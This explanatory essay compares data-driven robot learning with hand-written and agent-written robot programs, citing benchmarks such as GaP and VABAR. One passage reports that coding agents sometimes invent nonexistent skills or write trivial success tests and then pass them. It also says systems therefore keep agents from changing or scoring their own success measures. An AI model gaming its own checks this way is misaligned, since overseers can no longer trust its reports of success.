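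This assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says that robots will need much more, because their task is more complex. But they may need less, because vision-language-action models start from networks that have already learned from the internet. An hour of robot data also contains a different amount of information from an hour of reading. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words in an hour, while a robot that acts ten times a second records 36,000 actions, plus video.

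The calculation also assumes that collection never speeds up. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. But growth is expensive if people have to steer the robots by remote control, because eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year records about 0.23 years of data, so collecting 100,000 years of data would take roughly 44,000 operators ten years.

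Goldberg leaves out simulation because he considers it unreliable for handling objects. He also leaves out YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video because recovering precise three-dimensional motion from flat images is extremely hard. If either became usable for training, the gap would shrink sharply.

He recommends combining engineering with learning until robots are good enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics' package sorters gathered 22 years of data this way in four years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 18,000 years. Data from sorting packages also does little to help a robot fold shirts. His plan therefore depends on much larger fleets and on skills that carry over from one task to another.

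*Science Robotics* published the essay in August 2025 alongside a debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the live version in Atlanta that May. Daniela Rus argued that physical models work in controlled surroundings but can't capture tasks such as folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, its robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers had previously written by hand.

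Aude Billard replied that real robot data is scarce, unlike text and images, and that more data without an underlying structure may produce brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. Frank Park added that principles of motion and force can help researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured a combination, and described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted.

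Tedrake's observation is the most direct challenge to hand-coding, because much of a hand-written program specifies what to do when something goes wrong. But handling apples, where a few slips are acceptable, is a poor test of industrial reliability. The speakers also argued mainly about what data can eventually achieve, and Goldberg already agrees with Rus and Tedrake on that. Tedrake concluded that robots will probably need both data and models, and that nobody has settled which should take priority, or when.

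Another reply is that data collection could speed up. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a former supporter of hand-designed modules, points out that a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single arm once did. Its author now expects data to solve robotics "eventually", through systems that still consist of modules, each of them learned. Goldberg's figure assumes a constant rate of collection, which cheaper robots make less likely, so it is more useful as a measure of how little data existed in 2025 than as a forecast.

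### Programs written by coding agents

Coding agents are weakening the usual assumption in this dispute that hand-written parts need a lot of skilled labour. These agents are language-model systems that write, run and revise programs by themselves. *Code as Policies* introduced the basic method for robots in 2022. A person types "put the apple in the bowl", and a language model writes a short program that finds both objects, picks up the apple and places it. The program calls functions that engineers have already written for seeing and moving.

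People can read and edit such a program much as they would a hand-written one, because it has named steps and visible numbers. It is not hard-coded in the strict sense, though, because no person wrote it.

*CaP-X* (2026) added benchmark tasks and agents that revise their programs over several turns. A second model compares images from before and after the robot moves and reports what changed. According to Chen and colleagues, this model sometimes describes things that aren't there, and it can't judge numerical questions such as whether the arm can reach a certain point.

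In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested CaP-X, a code-writing agent, on 40 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 38.3% of trials, compared with 30.8% and 42.3% for two models that choose actions directly. The researchers' own agent, which picks grasps by looking at images, reached 45%. In a further test, removing the ready-made grasping tool cut CaP-X's success rate from 45% to 17.5% and their agent's from 50% to 37.5%. Much of CaP-X's success therefore came from a tool that people had built.

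### How Graph-as-Policy builds and repairs a program

Chen and colleagues' Graph-as-Policy (GaP) restricts the agents to a graph that resembles a state machine. Each node is a skill, such as taking a picture, finding an object or planning a path. Each arrow gives a condition for moving to another node or, unlike in an ordinary state machine, carries a result to it.

One of the tasks is to make popcorn in a pan on a stove. A person supplies a description of the task, 3D models of the objects and the range of positions where they may appear. One agent splits the job into segments, such as turning the knob and picking up the pan, and other agents build a small graph for each segment. A program then checks that every node receives the right kind of data. For instance, it catches a connection that sends an image to a node that requires a position.

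Next, the system runs the graph in simulation with the pan in many positions. It records the state before and after each node, including what touched what, so the agents can see where a run went wrong. They may change a node's settings, its connections or a short piece of code inside it, or swap the node for another skill. The system rejects any change that lowers success or speed on 100 new arrangements. When the score stops improving, the graph runs on the robot without the agents.

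The first popcorn graph succeeded only 33% of the time. It could turn the knob, but the simulator's record showed that the gripper often wasn't touching the pan, so the agents replaced the grasping skill. In the fourth round, they set the perception skill to look for the handle. The new grip changed how the pan sat in the hand, so over the next few rounds the agents adjusted the point where the arm set it down. The success rate rose to 94% in simulation, and a real arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

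The graph lets the agents repair one part without retraining everything, but fixing the grip here also required changing the placement.

The process needed fewer than 30 calls to a language model to generate a graph and up to 150 minutes of simulation to improve it. These figures leave out the work of building 51 skills and modelling the objects. The modelling may also come to take less work. Lorica (2026) reports in *I changed my mind about world models* that Goldberg's group gave an AI model a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, and the AI model built a simulation from it. In one real trial the robot then knocked the bar over, because nobody can reliably tell an object's mass from a video.

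### Results against learned policies and human experts

Chen and colleagues compared GaP with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on simulated grocery tasks. They also tested a combination in which the graph moved the arm's camera above the target and then handed control to the learned model. Each result comes from 100 arrangements.

| Method | Objects in their usual places | Objects and basket rearranged | Packing six items, varied positions |
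|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 20% | 18% |
| Graph, then π0.5 | 85% | 39% | 66% |
| Graph, then MolmoAct2 | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| GaP alone | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The learned models had trained on the usual arrangement, so the rearranged tasks tested them under distribution shift. GaP also had information about the workspace and models of the objects, which the learned models lacked. A factory can often supply that information, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen won't have it. The mixture helped when objects had moved, probably because the camera's new position gave the model a familiar view, but the same manoeuvre made the models perform worse when nothing had moved.

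A company can also use a learned model only for the cases that its ordinary program handles badly. Fortune (2026) reports that Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, uses a vision-language-action model for the most common situations in which a robot gets stuck and needs human help. So far, the evidence that this helps comes from Nomagic itself.

The comparison with a human expert used a simulated crate-washing task, in which two arms lift a crate, flip it and put it on a machine. GaP's graph succeeded in 143 of 150 trials and the expert's in 148. This difference could be due to chance, but an operator might notice it. In a three-hour run of 59 attempts, GaP's graph failed four times and the expert's once.

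GaP is also slow. Chen and colleagues give about 500 units an hour as the industrial standard, while their tuned grocery program managed 124 cycles an hour in simulation. Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. In five runs of plugging a cable into seven ports in ascending order, a real arm completed 32 of 35 insertions but got through all seven ports in only two runs.

Results on the VABAR benchmark of November 2026 were less favourable. Xie and colleagues compared graphs written by people with graphs that GaP generated using the language model Claude Opus 5, and both used the same skills. A third system, Claude Code, used the same language model without GaP's structure or library. The table gives the success rates for the harder version of four tasks and the average over all six tasks at both difficulty levels.

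| Task | Graph by a person | Graph by GaP | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear meshing | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Tool hanging | 81.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Syringe packing | 63% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Cable insertion | 30% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Average of 12 conditions | 67% | 31% | 2.5% |

People did better than agents in all 12 conditions. Both used the same skills, so the difference must come from how they connected the skills and chose their settings. The difference was small for the cable, where the motion skill was the weak part, and very large for hanging tools. Crate washing was nearly a tie, but it looks like a favourable case because it involves one kind of object whose position varies by only a few centimetres. Several researchers worked on both GaP and VABAR, so they had no obvious reason to make GaP look bad.

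Claude Code's low scores show that a strong language model is not enough on its own. Because Claude Code had neither the library nor the graph structure, we can't tell from its scores which of the two matters more.

A team from the company Comsysto Reply had a similar experience outside the laboratory. Its *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes how the team used coding agents heavily for six weeks, alongside their day jobs, to write a classical robot controller for a competition. They missed the top 30 and called the result mixed.

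### From writing code to setting goals and approving changes

When agents write the program, people still have to define success, but ENPIRE shows that they may need to supply little else. To teach a robot to fasten a zip tie, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the success detector must be. A coding agent then writes the detector. It settled on using two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view could be misleading. The agent also writes a routine that resets the scene after each attempt, and it revises both the detector and the routine according to the person's assessment.

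After that, the agents read research papers, change the training code, run the robot and study its failures unattended. The time to learn pin insertion fell from more than 90 minutes with one robot to about 40 minutes with eight, though the agents' use of the language model grew faster than the number of robots.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on several real tasks, but they count a run as a success if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99%. Retrying is reasonable for a pin that the robot can pick up again, but someone setting goals for a surgical robot would need a different measure.

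Success in simulation was again a poor predictor of success in the real world. Three coding agents all learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed on a real robot.

The person who sets the goal must also keep the agents from changing it. Chen and colleagues warn that coding agents sometimes invent skills that don't exist or write a trivial test of success and then pass it. GaP therefore separates the agents that write a graph from the process that tests it. In ENPIRE, the agents can't alter the success detector once the improvement stage begins. Yu's AgenticRobotics fixes the goal at the start and doesn't let the agents that do the work report their own scores. All three systems prevent agents from controlling how their own work is measured.

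People usually decide whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one, but AgenticRobotics also automates this decision. It is hard because the scores are noisy. In one simulated project, a version scored 63% in 100 trials and became the best on record, but it averaged 56.5% over 1,200 trials. Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates the winner's true success rate by about 10 percentage points. A stricter rule, which accepts a new version outright only if it scores at least 12 points higher, almost eliminated false promotions.

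However, Yu admits that the system did not choose better checkpoints (saved versions of a network) than a human would. The test used eight checkpoints from one training run and set aside five tasks for the final comparison. The last checkpoint succeeded in 60% of trials on those tasks. Yu's selection rules chose checkpoints that averaged between 50% and 53.9%, while random search averaged 54.4%. The checkpoints that did best on the selection tasks were different from those that did best on the final five, so more careful measurement didn't help much.

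The "human" here was only the rule "take the last checkpoint", and the run improved steadily, which favours that rule. In a run that got worse towards the end, measuring might have done better. So far, the evidence supports using such a system to prevent mistakes while nobody is watching, but not to replace a person's judgement about which policy is best.

A warehouse trial by Ambi Robotics shows why approval should also involve tests on real robots. According to the company, as Lorica reports, agents analysed 500 events from working robots and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. The company tested all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two reduced throughput. The third increased it by 4.2 packages an hour, and the company installed it on 30% of its US fleet.

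Ambi Robotics has advertised rates of more than 325 parcels an hour, and at that rate the gain is about 1.3%. Lorica gives no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether such a small improvement is real. The two failures are more informative, because all three fixes had looked good enough to try. If someone had approved them after reading the code, two would have slowed the robots down. When proposals take hours instead of weeks, testing them may become most of the work.

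### Can people read a program that no person wrote?

A graph written by a coding agent keeps some of the interpretability of hand-written code. An engineer can trace an action to its cause, because each node has a name and a record of its inputs and outputs. No agent changes the graph on the robot, so it stays the same from one run to the next, and the engineer can reproduce a fault and edit the node responsible, as she could with a person's program.

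The reasons behind the program will be harder to understand. A programmer usually remembers why her robot sets the pan down two centimetres to the left, or can ask the colleague who wrote that line. In an agent's graph, a reader sees only the number. In the popcorn graph, the placement resulted from the new grip, and someone who didn't know this might "correct" it and bring back the old failure. The record of rehearsals contains the reason, so a team should keep it with the program.

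Some lines of code are easy to read but don't help a person predict what the robot will do. Lee and colleagues point out that a program may generate many possible grasps and execute the highest-scoring one. Anyone can read that rule, but they can't tell from it where the robot will take hold of a cup, because that depends on how the grasps are scored. Lee and colleagues also argue that failures become harder to trace as agents build new functions on old ones. Their own system competes with these programs, but the criticism applies equally to code that people write around a learned component.

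Code size is another problem. The Pragmatic Engineer, a general software newsletter, reports complaints from company founders and engineers that agents produce bloated code that is hard to maintain. Robot programs may be less affected if agents can only connect tested skills, as in GaP, but the code inside GaP's nodes can still grow. The automatic check on a graph's connections doesn't prevent this growth or prove that the robot will behave safely.

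Chen et al. and Xie et al. measured how often the programs succeeded and how fast they ran, but not how easily people could repair them. An engineer could test this by shifting one placement by two centimetres in a graph that an agent wrote and in one that a colleague wrote, then timing how long people who have seen neither graph take to find the fault in each. If they take much longer with the agent's graph, maintenance will use up some of the hours the agent saved in programming.
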